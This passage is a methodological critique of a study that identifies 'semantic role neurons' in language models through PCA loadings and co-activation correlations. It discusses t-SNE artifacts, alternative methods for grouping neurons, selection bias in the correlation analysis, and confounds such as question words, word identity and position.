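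| Model | Neurons in the layer | Explained by first two components | If spread evenly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 | 19.2% | 0.39% | 49 |
| Small | 1,024 | 14.8% | 0.20% | 76 |
| Base | 2,048 | 10.1% | 0.10% | 103 |
| Medium | 3,072 | 7.3% | 0.07% | 112 |

A wider layer has more components to share the variance, so the top two would usually explain less even if nothing else changed. This could account for the falling share, which Griffiths and Musolesi suggest means that larger models have more distributed representations. But compared with an even spread, the variance is more concentrated in the larger models.

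They also take the 14.8% in the Small model as a sign that roles occupy a higher-dimensional space that linear projections do not fully capture. This does not follow, because the figure covers all variation in the activations, including variation due to topic, vocabulary and position. In the two-neuron example, the first component explains 95% of the variance, but roles account for only 3% of the variation along it. The second component explains only 5%, but roles account for 48% of the variation along it. A role could lie along a single direction that explains 1% of the variance and still be easy to read with a linear classifier.

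In plots of the final layer, coloured by role, agents are partly separate from other phrases in all four models, but themes, times, locations and other roles overlap heavily. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that roles form "distinct clusters" whose separation increases in deeper layers. The published plots show only the final layer of each model, so they provide no evidence about changes with depth.

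### What a t-SNE plot can show

Half of the plots use PCA and the other half t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat map so that near neighbours in the original space stay close together. If $d_{ij}$ is the original distance between points $i$ and $j$, t-SNE first calculates how strongly $j$ counts as a neighbour of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

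The scale $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours each point has. The method averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get $p_{ij}$. It defines a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ from distances on the map and moves the map points to minimize $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Unlike PCA, t-SNE gives no loadings, so it cannot be used to choose neurons.

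*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE shows clusters under standard assumptions about well-separated data. However, a map with clear clusters can also come from data that is barely clustered. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) trace this to a property of t-SNE: adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the result unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels.

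For example, suppose points are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances gives distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% further apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues took measurements of 2,638 cells and built a second dataset with much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable map. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and gave an example in which adding a single point destroys two visible clusters.

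A t-SNE plot can also fail to show clusters that are clear in the data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples from several fields in which changing the perplexity does not solve the problem. The partial grouping of agents is therefore a reason to test for separation in the original activations, and the overlap of the other roles is not evidence that the model fails to distinguish them. A direct test would measure how accurately a simple classifier separates each pair of roles on new sentences.

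### Other ways to group neurons

Other methods differ from PCA mainly in what they optimise. For most of them, the table also shows the weights they would give the clear and noisy neurons in the two-neuron example and how well the weighted sum would separate the groups. These calculated values assume normally distributed noise and enough data to estimate the weights accurately.

| Method | What it optimises | Uses role labels | Weights (clear, noisy) | d-prime |
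|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, first component | Variance | No | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.34 |
| PCA on standardised activations | Variance after equalising the neurons | No | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.44 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Accurate reconstruction from few active features | No | Depends on settings | – |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | Accurate reconstruction from groups that are added, never subtracted | No | Depends on settings | – |
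| Independent component analysis | Distance from a normal distribution | No | 1.00, 0.03 | 2.03 |
| Difference of means | Gap between group means | Yes | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Gap relative to spread | Yes | 1.00, 0.03 | 2.03 |
| Sparse probing with one neuron | Accuracy using a fixed number of neurons | Yes | 1.00, 0 | 2.00 |

Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to reproduce a model's activations from a few active features. In the form given in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they compute features $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$ from activations $x$:

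$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and training penalises both reconstruction errors and features that are active too often. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error if both steps are linear. A sparse autoencoder usually has far more features than neurons, and their directions do not have to be perpendicular, so it can represent overlapping features that PCA has to mix. High-variance neurons still contribute more to the reconstruction error unless researchers rescale the activations.

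A second reconstruction method works directly on feed-forward neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put the activations of a layer on many tokens into a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ shows how strongly each token uses each group. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column, so the groups are small. Because $Y$ cannot be negative, a group never represents one concept when its score is high and an opposite one when its score is low, unlike the invented component for agents and locations. Ordinary non-negative factorisation would also require $Z$ and $A$ to be non-negative, which rules out layers with GELU.

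Shafran and colleagues tested these groups on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. The groups matched descriptions of their concepts about as well as features from large public sparse autoencoders did, and better than features from autoencoders of the same size trained on the same feed-forward activations. In Llama and Gemma, the groups also steered generated text towards a concept better than sparse autoencoders did, and often at least as well as a difference of means. A language model judged the generated text, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human scores on 50 examples. The tests used fewer than 500 groups per layer and did not include PCA.

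Their most relevant finding for semantic roles is that the groups of neurons for different days of the week shared a core, though each group also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other days. A procedure that gives each neuron exactly one label would misrepresent the shared neurons, and could do the same to neurons shared by times and locations.

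Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution. It first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, so a noisy neuron's high variance no longer gives it more weight. In the two-neuron example, the noisy neuron's activations are almost normally distributed, while the clear neuron's have a flatter peak because they combine two separate groups. Using kurtosis, a common measure of departure from a normal distribution, ICA would find the best direction without any labels.

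This success depends on the groups being equal in size. If agents made up 21% of the phrases, as in the QA-SRL data, the excess kurtosis would be nearly zero even along the best direction, and kurtosis-based ICA would miss that direction. ICA based on other measures can behave differently, and real activations are not normally distributed within each role.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of three language models. Classifiers using a few of its components consistently outperformed those using PCA components and were competitive with those using sparse autoencoder features. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied ICA to the outputs that feed-forward blocks add to the stream, not to the neurons inside them. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify news, setting one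 group of 36 of the 9,216 outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 86% to 57%, while zeroing a different group of 37 left it at 85%. A group of outputs can therefore be active together and still have little effect on accuracy. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses a related form of ICA to decide which neurons to keep when making a model smaller.

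These methods can find patterns that nobody has labelled, but researchers looking for semantic roles already have labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that methods using labels often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. It also cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most alternatives, although PCA can outperform sparse autoencoders at some tasks that involve locating information in a model.

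The simplest method with labels is the difference of means, $w = \mu_r - \mu_{-r}$, where each $\mu$ is now a vector with one entry per neuron. It ignores noise, which is why it gives the clear and noisy neurons equal weight. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by using $S$, the covariance matrix within groups:

$$w \propto S^{-1}(\mu_r - \mu_{-r}) .$$

For a layer of 1,024 neurons, $S$ has 524,800 distinct entries, so the weights are unreliable without regularisation or a lot of data. A large weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is role-selective, because a neuron with no information about roles can get one if its activity helps to cancel noise in another neuron.

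Sparse probing is better suited to finding a few neurons. Researchers rank the neurons by how well each one separates a role, train a classifier on only the top $k$, and test it on new examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used this method on feed-forward neurons. Some versions, including the benchmark used by Liu and Han, rank by the difference between means, which would leave the clear and noisy neurons tied. Ranking by d-prime or correlation avoids this tie.

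Varying $k$ also shows how widely information about a role is spread across neurons. In the example with 100 weak neurons, a classifier using five of them would label about 59% of phrases correctly, and one using all 100 would label about 84% correctly. The same approach could test the PCA procedure by comparing a classifier trained on the 20 neurons it selects from a layer with one trained on the 20 neurons most correlated with the roles. Griffiths and Musolesi do not report this comparison, so it is unclear whether the neurons they removed were the most role-selective in their models.

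## Measuring whether same-role neurons fire together

After selecting neurons by their loadings, Griffiths and Musolesi checked whether neurons with the same role label tend to be active on the same examples. Same-role neurons were somewhat more correlated than different-role neurons, a difference they describe as functional co-activation. But the selection method could produce this difference by itself, and so could the fact that two neurons respond to the same role.

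### The correlations

For each pair of selected neurons $i$ and $j$, they calculated the Pearson correlation over all $N$ validation examples:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k}(a_i^{(k)}-\bar a_i)(a_j^{(k)}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}(a_i^{(k)}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k}(a_j^{(k)}-\bar a_j)^2}} .$$

Here $a_i^{(k)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on example $k$, and $\bar a_i$ is its mean. They then divided the pairs by whether the two neurons had the same role label, and subtracted one average from the other:

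$$\Delta\rho = \bar\rho_{\text{within}} - \bar\rho_{\text{across}} .$$

The co-activation separation is the average correlation for same-role neuron pairs minus the average for different-role pairs. These averages were about 0.24 and 0.10, a separation of 0.14. Griffiths and Musolesi do not state whether the averages cover one model or all four.

Individual pairs vary much more than that, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4. If the correlations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, a random same-role pair would be more correlated than a random different-role pair only about 61% of the time, and about a quarter of same-role pairs would be negatively correlated. Sampling error cannot explain this spread, because it would be only about 0.03 with as few as 1,000 examples. The paper calls the groupings "weak but present".

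The same-role average may also describe mostly one kind of neuron, because a group of $n$ neurons contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which gives large groups a disproportionate share. If a layer's 20 selected neurons were 12 for quantity, four for time, two for agents and two for locations, 66 of the 74 same-role pairs would be pairs of quantity neurons. Quantity neurons do dominate in the Small model. If Griffiths and Musolesi counted them under ARG2 here, the average mainly reflects a category whose neurons they never ablated. If they discarded them as noise, the average for a layer like this one would include only eight pairs.

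### Separation and depth

Griffiths and Musolesi fitted a power law to the separation in each layer:

$$\Delta\rho(l) = \alpha\,(l/L)^{\beta} .$$

Here $l$ is the layer's position and $L$ is the number of layers in the model. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.29 \pm 0.05$ and $\beta = 1.31 \pm 0.51$, with an $R^2$ of 0.53. On this curve, the separation is about 0.05 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.12 halfway through and 0.29 at the end.

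An exponent of zero would mean no change with depth. If ±0.51 is a standard error, the fitted exponent is 2.6 standard errors above zero, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many layers were fitted, which the paper does not state. The p-value would be about 0.02 with all 20 layers of the four models and about 0.12 with only the four layers of the Small model. Both calculations assume that layers are independent, but layers of the same network are not.

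The shape of the curve is even less certain. With 20 layers, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.2 to 2.4, which allows for a curve that rises early and then levels off, a straight line, or a curve that stays low until the last few layers. The fit also leaves almost half of the variation between layers unexplained ($R^2 = 0.53$). And because a power law with a positive exponent always starts at zero, the fit provides little evidence about whether the earliest layers have any separation.

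Later layers tended to have more separation in these models, but the figures do not establish a particular curve or show that roles become more modular with depth. At least in the Small model, the mix of roles being compared also changes with depth.

### How selection can produce separation

The covariance matrix that PCA uses to select the neurons also determines how strongly they correlate. If component $m$ has variance $\lambda_m$ and neuron $i$ has loading $u_{mi}$ on it, the covariance of two neurons is a sum over all components:

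$$C_{ij} = \sum_m \lambda_m\, u_{mi}\, u_{mj} .$$

Choosing two neurons for their large loadings on the same component makes one term of this sum large. Let $s_i$ be the share of neuron $i$'s variance that comes from the component. Dividing the term by the two neurons' standard deviations gives its contribution to their correlation:

$$\pm\sqrt{s_i s_j} .$$

The contribution is positive if the two loadings have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. A component that accounts for 24% of the variance of each of two neurons, with loadings of the same sign, contributes 0.24, which equals the whole reported same-role average.

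Other components can offset some of this. For any two neurons, the products $u_{mi}u_{mj}$ add up to zero over all components, so a positive product on one component comes with negative products elsewhere. If every other component had the same variance $\lambda_0$, the covariance would be

$$C_{ij} = (\lambda_m - \lambda_0)\,u_{mi}\,u_{mj} .$$

Neurons with same-sign loadings on a high-variance component therefore tend to be positively correlated. On a low-variance component, neurons with same-sign loadings tend to be negatively correlated, and those with opposite-sign loadings tend to be positively correlated. In the earlier example of two neurons with standardised activations, the loadings on the second component are 0.71 and −0.71, and the correlation is +0.12.

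A component that mostly tracks sentence length rather than role could still pass the F-test. Its top five neurons would be correlated because of sentence length, but if they all received the same role label, their pairs would count as same-role pairs.

The size of the effect depends on the signs of the loadings, which the selection ignores, and on the unpublished rule for assigning each neuron a role. The next table assumes that a component accounts for 30% of the variance in each of its five selected neurons and that the other components contribute nothing.

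| Signs of the five loadings | Labelling rule | Same-role average | Different-role average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | One role per component | 0.30 | – |
| Four against one | One role per component | 0.06 | – |
| Three against two | One role per component | −0.06 | – |
| Three against two | One role for each sign | 0.30 | −0.30 |

With one role per component and random signs, selection would not change the average correlation but would widen the spread. The last row is the most misleading because it gives a separation of 0.60 without any functional grouping. It could arise if each neuron were labeled with the role on which it was most active. The positive average that Griffiths and Musolesi found for different-role pairs makes this extreme case unlikely, but a much weaker version would be enough to produce 0.14.

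This is a form of double dipping, which also occurs in genetics. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) describes analyses that estimate a hidden variable from the activity of many genes and then test the same genes for association with it. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that using data twice is acceptable when the second result is independent of the first. Loadings and correlations calculated from the same covariance matrix do not meet that condition.

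### Shared tuning and residual correlation

Two neurons can also correlate because both respond to the same role. With $p_r$ again the share of phrases with role $r$, and $\mu_{ri}$ the mean activation of neuron $i$ on them, their covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j) = \sum_r p_r(\mu_{ri}-\mu_i)(\mu_{rj}-\mu_j) + \sum_r p_r\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j \mid r) .$$

The first part comes from shared tuning, where the two neurons' average activations rise and fall together from role to role. The second is the residual covariance, which measures how the neurons vary together among phrases with the same role. Neuroscientists call the corresponding correlations signal correlation and noise correlation.

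Suppose that two neurons are each more active on agents by 1.4 standard deviations and are otherwise unrelated, so that their activations are independent within each role. If the standard deviation within each group is 1 and agents make up 20.8% of phrases, shared tuning gives a covariance of

$$0.208 \times 0.792 \times 1.4^2 = 0.323 .$$

Each neuron has a variance of 1 + 0.323, so the correlation is

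$$\frac{0.323}{1.323} = 0.24 .$$

This matches the reported same-role average, although the neurons share only their preference for agents. Finding that agent neurons correlate with each other may therefore add little to the finding that they prefer agents.

The same preference produces different correlations for different roles, because a rare role accounts for less of a neuron's total variance.

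| Role | Share of answers | Correlation from a shared gap of 1.4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | 55.8% | 0.33 |
| Agent | 20.8% | 0.24 |
| Time | 8.2% | 0.13 |
| Location | 5.6% | 0.09 |

A layer's separation can therefore change because its neurons are for more common or rarer roles, even if every neuron is equally selective. This is one reason to be cautious about the trend with depth.

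Neurons for different roles have a reported average correlation of 0.10, which shared tuning does not explain. An agent neuron and a time neuron with the same gap of 1.4 standard deviations would have a correlation of about −0.03, because no phrase has both labels. The positive correlations probably reflect overlapping preferences or some influence that raises the activity of many neurons at once.

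### Controls for selection and tuning

Subtracting each neuron's mean for each role before calculating the correlations would remove the effect of shared tuning. In the example with two agent neurons, the correlation would fall from 0.24 to zero. Labelling errors would leave some correlation, about 0.05 if 15% of the phrases labelled as agents were not agents.

Subtracting the role means would do little to correct for selection. If roles account for only 0.3% of the variance in a component's scores, the other 99.7% remains, and the selected neurons would still correlate because of it.

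Measuring the correlations on held-out sentences guards against loadings that are large by chance, because the correlations behind them would shrink or disappear on new sentences. It doesn't rule out sentence length as the explanation, because neurons that track length will also track it in new sentences. A held-out separation of 0.14 would therefore show that the pattern is repeatable, but not that it has to do with roles.

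Another control is to shuffle the role labels and rerun the whole pipeline. *Mass-Univariate Hypothesis Testing on MEEG Data using Cross-Validation* (2014), a paper on brain recordings, used this kind of control 1,000 times to check a multi-stage analysis and found no significant data points. The test needs an adjustment for role neurons because components would hardly ever pass the F-test with shuffled labels, usually leaving no neurons to correlate.

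A more useful version would replace the threshold with a set of components matched in number and variance to those selected with the real labels. Researchers would take the top five neurons from each component, assign roles by the original rule and calculate the separation. This would show how much separation comes from choosing neurons by their loadings. A larger separation with the real labels, on held-out sentences and after subtracting the role means, would be evidence of a link between same-role neurons beyond their shared preference. Griffiths and Musolesi report none of these controls for their correlations.

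### Neurons that fire together can have different effects

Correlation measures how two neurons' activations vary together, but each neuron's effect also depends on its output vector $v_i$. Suppose two neurons both activate at 2.0 on "the baker" and zero on everything else, so their correlation is 1. If one adds 0.5 to the start score for each unit of activation and the other subtracts 0.5, their effects cancel. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, deleting either neuron would change the score by 1.0, but deleting both would leave it unchanged.

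Neurons can also have the same effect without firing together. One might respond to agents that are names and another to agents that are pronouns, while both add the same vector to the residual stream. Their activations could then be negatively correlated. Comparing the output vectors of correlated neurons would be a simple first check on whether they belong in the same group.

### Earlier work on co-activation modules

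Researchers had grouped feed-forward neurons by co-activation before, originally to make models faster. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, worked with T5, a family of language models that use ReLU. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons. They therefore divided each layer into groups of 32 neurons, called experts, and computed only the experts most likely to be active. To form the groups, they scored each pair of neurons by

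$$\text{co-activation}(n,m) = \sum_x h_n^{(x)}\,h_m^{(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[h_n^{(x)}>0,\;h_m^{(x)}>0\right],$$

where $h_n^{(x)}$ is the value of neuron $n$ on input $x$ before ReLU. They then divided the neurons so that pairs with high scores tended to fall in the same group. This score does not subtract the means, so two neurons that are often active can score highly even if their activity is unrelated.

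The table shows accuracy in per cent when T5-Large used only 20% of its feed-forward neurons and a small trained network chose the experts.

| How the neurons were grouped | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Reading (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping, all neurons used | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| At random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| By similar input weights | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| By co-activation | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

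Grouping neurons by co-activation beat random grouping but did no better overall than grouping them by input weights. When the true activations were used to choose which groups to compute, random groups reached 80.0% on the reading task and co-activation groups 80.8%. Much of the advantage over random grouping therefore came from making it easier to predict which groups to compute. This is useful for speed but is not evidence that each group has a function. BERT uses GELU, so the team had to switch it to ReLU and train it further before grouping its neurons.

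Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) then asked, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, whether such groups correspond to functions. They tested 576 narrow abilities, such as distinguishing two senses of a word, and identified the 1% of neurons in each layer that best predicted each one. In T5, 33.8% of the groups formed by the earlier method contained significantly more word-sense neurons than expected by chance. But so did 25.2% of random groups, because the significance test treated the abilities as independent when the same neurons often predicted several of them. The difference was clearer for whole tasks such as sentiment classification, with 12.0% of the method's groups passing the test against 0.7% of random groups.

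When more than 6% of neurons were affected, adding noise to entire experts also harmed accuracy more than adding it to the same number of individually chosen neurons. The team concluded that neurons within an expert cooperate. They did not make the same comparison with random groups, so some of the effect could come from disturbing neurons in blocks.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tests groups by their effects on the output. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, instead of neurons. It links features in neighbouring layers if their correlation over the tokens of one prompt is above 0.9, and discards features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. The correlation threshold is easier to pass than it seems, because two features that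 are active only on the same single token of a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, however they behave on other prompts.

When Deng and colleagues removed the co-activating groups, only two or three had a marked effect for most prompts, so co-activation alone did not show which groups mattered to the model's output. Removing the group for the country in a question and amplifying the group for another country made the model answer about the second country 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they used only the most influential feature for each country. Some groups were more specific to their task than others. Removing groups for facts about countries left accuracy on the other tasks at 93% or higher, while removing groups for changing verbs (into the past tense, for example) reduced accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%.

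*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped neurons by their estimated contribution to performance in a domain. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, replacing the activations of the top 0.1% of language neurons with their values on another input reduced accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. *EMO* (2026) builds groups into the model instead of searching for them. During training, all tokens in a document must use the same pool of experts, which leads different sets of experts to specialise in different subjects.

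The closest successor to the correlation analysis is Shilov, Fel and colleagues' *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the predicted next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This correction prevents neurons that are important on many prompts from seeming related to everything.

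They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing almost all other feed-forward neurons in the tested layers largely preserved the prediction. In a comparison using one million prompts, groups found with activation and gradient passed on 9.94% of test prompts. Groups found from activation alone passed on 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly below the 2.91% for a baseline that shuffled neurons between groups. The rankings used to find these groups were based on activation size instead of correlations and covered only the final token of each prompt, so they do not directly test the method used for role neurons. The results do show that neurons can be strongly active together without forming a group that the model depends on.

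## What besides a semantic role can make a neuron look role-selective

Agents in English tend to be people, come early in the sentence, be its grammatical subject and be the answer to "who" questions. A neuron that responded to any one of these properties would score well as an agent neuron without responding to the agent role itself. None of the scores, components or correlations described so far can separate a role from the cues that usually accompany it.

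### The question word

The models read the question before the sentence, so a "time neuron" could just be responding to the word "when". He et al. counted how often each question word went with each PropBank role in the newswire part of their data. The percentages and correlations below are calculated from those counts.

| Question word | Its most common role | Share of its questions with that role | Share of that role's questions that use the word | Correlation with the role |
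|---|---|---|---|---|
| when | time | 89% | 78% | 0.82 |
| who | agent | 80% | 77% | 0.70 |
| what | theme | 70% | 85% | 0.57 |
| where | location | 42% | 56% | 0.47 |
| how | manner | 35% | 57% | 0.43 |

The last column describes an imaginary neuron that outputs 1 if the question contains the word and 0 otherwise. Its output doesn't depend on the sentence, yet the "when" version has a correlation of 0.82 with the time role, which would probably put it at the top of any list of time neurons. "Where" and "how" are less reliable signs of a role than they seem. Many "where" questions ask about a verb's numbered arguments instead of a location in the PropBank sense, and one annotator asked "Where had someone held something?" about cash "on hand".

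The rest of the question can also indicate the role. "Who beat someone?" asks for the agent and "Who did someone beat?" asks for the theme, so a neuron that responded to "did someone" as well as "who" could distinguish the roles better than the table suggests.

Griffiths and Musolesi report no control for the question, and they do not state which tokens they pooled in their neuron analysis. Even if they averaged over only the answer's tokens, attention could have copied information about the question word to those tokens. This problem is absent only if the question was not in the model's input.

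The existing data allow a partial check. The counts in He et al. include 414 agents that answer a "what" question, such as the brokerage houses in "What added something?", and 285 themes that answer a "who" question. A neuron that tracks agents should respond to these agents but not to these themes.

### What information reaches the first two layers

The Small model's agent, location and manner neurons are concentrated in layers 0 and 1, which Griffiths and Musolesi take as a sign that role encoding begins early. Whether that is plausible depends on what information neurons in those layers receive.

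In layer 0, a neuron processing "kitchen" receives that word, its position and a mixture of the earlier words, with weights that depend only on the words and their positions. This lets it detect that "in the" came just before, or that the question contained "when". In layer 1, the mixture is made of vectors that already contain information about their own context, so the model can combine facts in two steps. For "The child was bitten by the dog", layer 0 could add to the vector for "by" the fact that "was bitten" came before it, and layer 1 could pass this on to "the dog". A neuron in layer 1 could therefore respond to a real role, and one in layer 0 could approximate a role by adding up cues.

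A model that reads from left to right cannot use the verb when it processes a phrase that comes before it, however many layers it has. "The dog bit the child" and "The dog was bitten by the child" begin with the same two words. If both follow the same question, or no question, every neuron has the same activation on "the dog" in both sentences, although the dog is the agent in one and the theme in the other. Activity on a phrase before the verb can therefore reflect only the phrase's likely role, given the question, the noun and the position. Most English agents come before their verb, so an agent neuron found by averaging activations over the answer's tokens, which are the natural ones to use, may instead respond to phrases that are likely to be agents.

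The early location would be expected if the neurons respond to words, positions and neighbouring prepositions, since all of that is available in layer 0, but it is also compatible with early role encoding. The published layer counts are weak evidence that the neurons encode roles for two other reasons. Agent neurons in later layers may have been excluded because quantity neurons took most of the places. Also, when Griffiths and Musolesi trained probes on each layer of the Small model to find answers, the probes did best at the very end of the network (22.5% F1), not in the layers with the most agent, location and manner neurons.

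### Word identity

A neuron that responds only to the word "yesterday" would look selective for time, because the word is nearly always a time phrase. But in "The baker remembered yesterday", it is the theme. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the activity in feed-forward neurons depends on the word rather than its meaning. They studied polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides, for example, may only be responding to the word "bank", although researchers often attribute polysemanticity to superposition.

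They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from SemCor, a corpus in which people have marked the sense of each word. They then compared activations on pairs of sentences in which the target word was the same or different and its meaning was the same or different. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word with two different meanings produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. They summarised this as a ratio, where each $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair:

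$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}} .$$

In GPT-2, the ratio $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $S$, and the two effects add up (which was roughly true in the data), the ratio equals $(F-S)/(F+S)$. The word's share of the total is then $(1+R_{\mathrm{lex}})/2$, not the ratio itself, which gives 87% in the first layer and just under two thirds in the last. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so this probably overstates the word's effect somewhat.

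GPT-2 has 12 layers and the Small model has four, so the percentages do not carry over. The trend across layers is still relevant, because word identity matters most in the earliest layers, where the agent, location and manner neurons were found. At least in layer 0, these neurons are more likely to be responding to words and their neighbours than to semantic roles.

Ait Hou and Hwa also classified single neurons, calling a neuron sense-selective if its activations on a word's two meanings differed by more than 2 standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. For a typical word, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective. Some of these could have passed the threshold by chance. The words had between five and 15 sentences per meaning. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons unrelated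 to meaning would pass with five sentences per meaning, and about 0.03% with ten. In a separate search that ignored meaning, they found neurons that responded reliably to one word and much less to others. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

To test whether the distinction affects the model's predictions, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons with their averages, in all layers of GPT-2 at once, and repeated this for 53 words. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text (unrelated to the t-SNE setting of the same name). Specificity is the size of the difference between the two changes.

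| Neurons removed | Specificity | Change on sentences with meaning A | Change on sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Selective for meaning A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that removing sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. That figure matches an average over the two selective groups, and most of it comes from meaning B. For meaning A, removing the selective neurons raised perplexity (+0.55) by less than removing random neurons lowered it (−0.64). Specificity for meaning A was only about twice the random value. Their table has no margins of error. A second measure also supports the distinction, since removing the sense-selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy at choosing words that fit the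 intended meaning by 8 points from 73%, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point.

"Sense-blind" is too strong a name for the second group. Classifiers using these neurons identified the meaning only 41.9% of the time in the main data but 83.6% in a second dataset, compared with 88.3% for all neurons. Small differences across many neurons can add up, as with the 100 weak agent neurons described earlier.

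Ait Hou and Hwa report that the proposed correction, removing 50 directions from GPT-2's activations, makes synonyms more similar than the two meanings of one word. But the changes they list, a rise of 0.031 for the same word and a fall of 0.116 for synonyms, would widen the original gap instead of reversing it. These results therefore don't justify relying on the correction to remove word identity from role neurons. The four-way comparison is more useful because it works equally well with roles in place of meanings.

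### Animacy, position, subjects and prepositions

Agents are usually people or animals, and themes are often things, so a neuron that responds to living things can look selective for agents. In "The lorry hit the baker", the agent is a thing and the theme is a person, so this neuron would respond to the theme. Such neurons are plausible because language models appear to encode whether a noun is animate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence for this, including a study that traced animacy's influence on the choice between active and passive sentences to particular attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

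Position is even easier to detect, because the four models add a learned position vector to every token and layer 0 receives it directly. A word's position in the input shifts with the length of the question before it, but the separator token marks where the sentence starts. A neuron that responds to the first few words after the separator would respond to most agents, and also to "Yesterday" in "Yesterday the baker cut the bread".

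A neuron for grammatical subjects would be harder to tell from an agent neuron, since the two differ mainly in passives and in sentences like "The window broke". *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), for example, trains networks on sequences of related sentences and finds one unit in a network's compressed layer that captured both whether a sentence was active or passive and whether its subject was an agent or a theme. Voice and subject role change together in passives, so a test needs active sentences with theme subjects to separate them.

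A neuron that responds to a preposition can look selective for any of several roles. "By the child" may name an agent, "by the river" a location and "by noon" a time. "In the kitchen" is a location, but He and colleagues' annotators also gave "in the final" as the answer to "When did someone beat someone?". The annotators sometimes left the preposition out of an answer, as with "1973" from "resigned in 1973", but attention can still carry information about "in" from the previous token to "1973".

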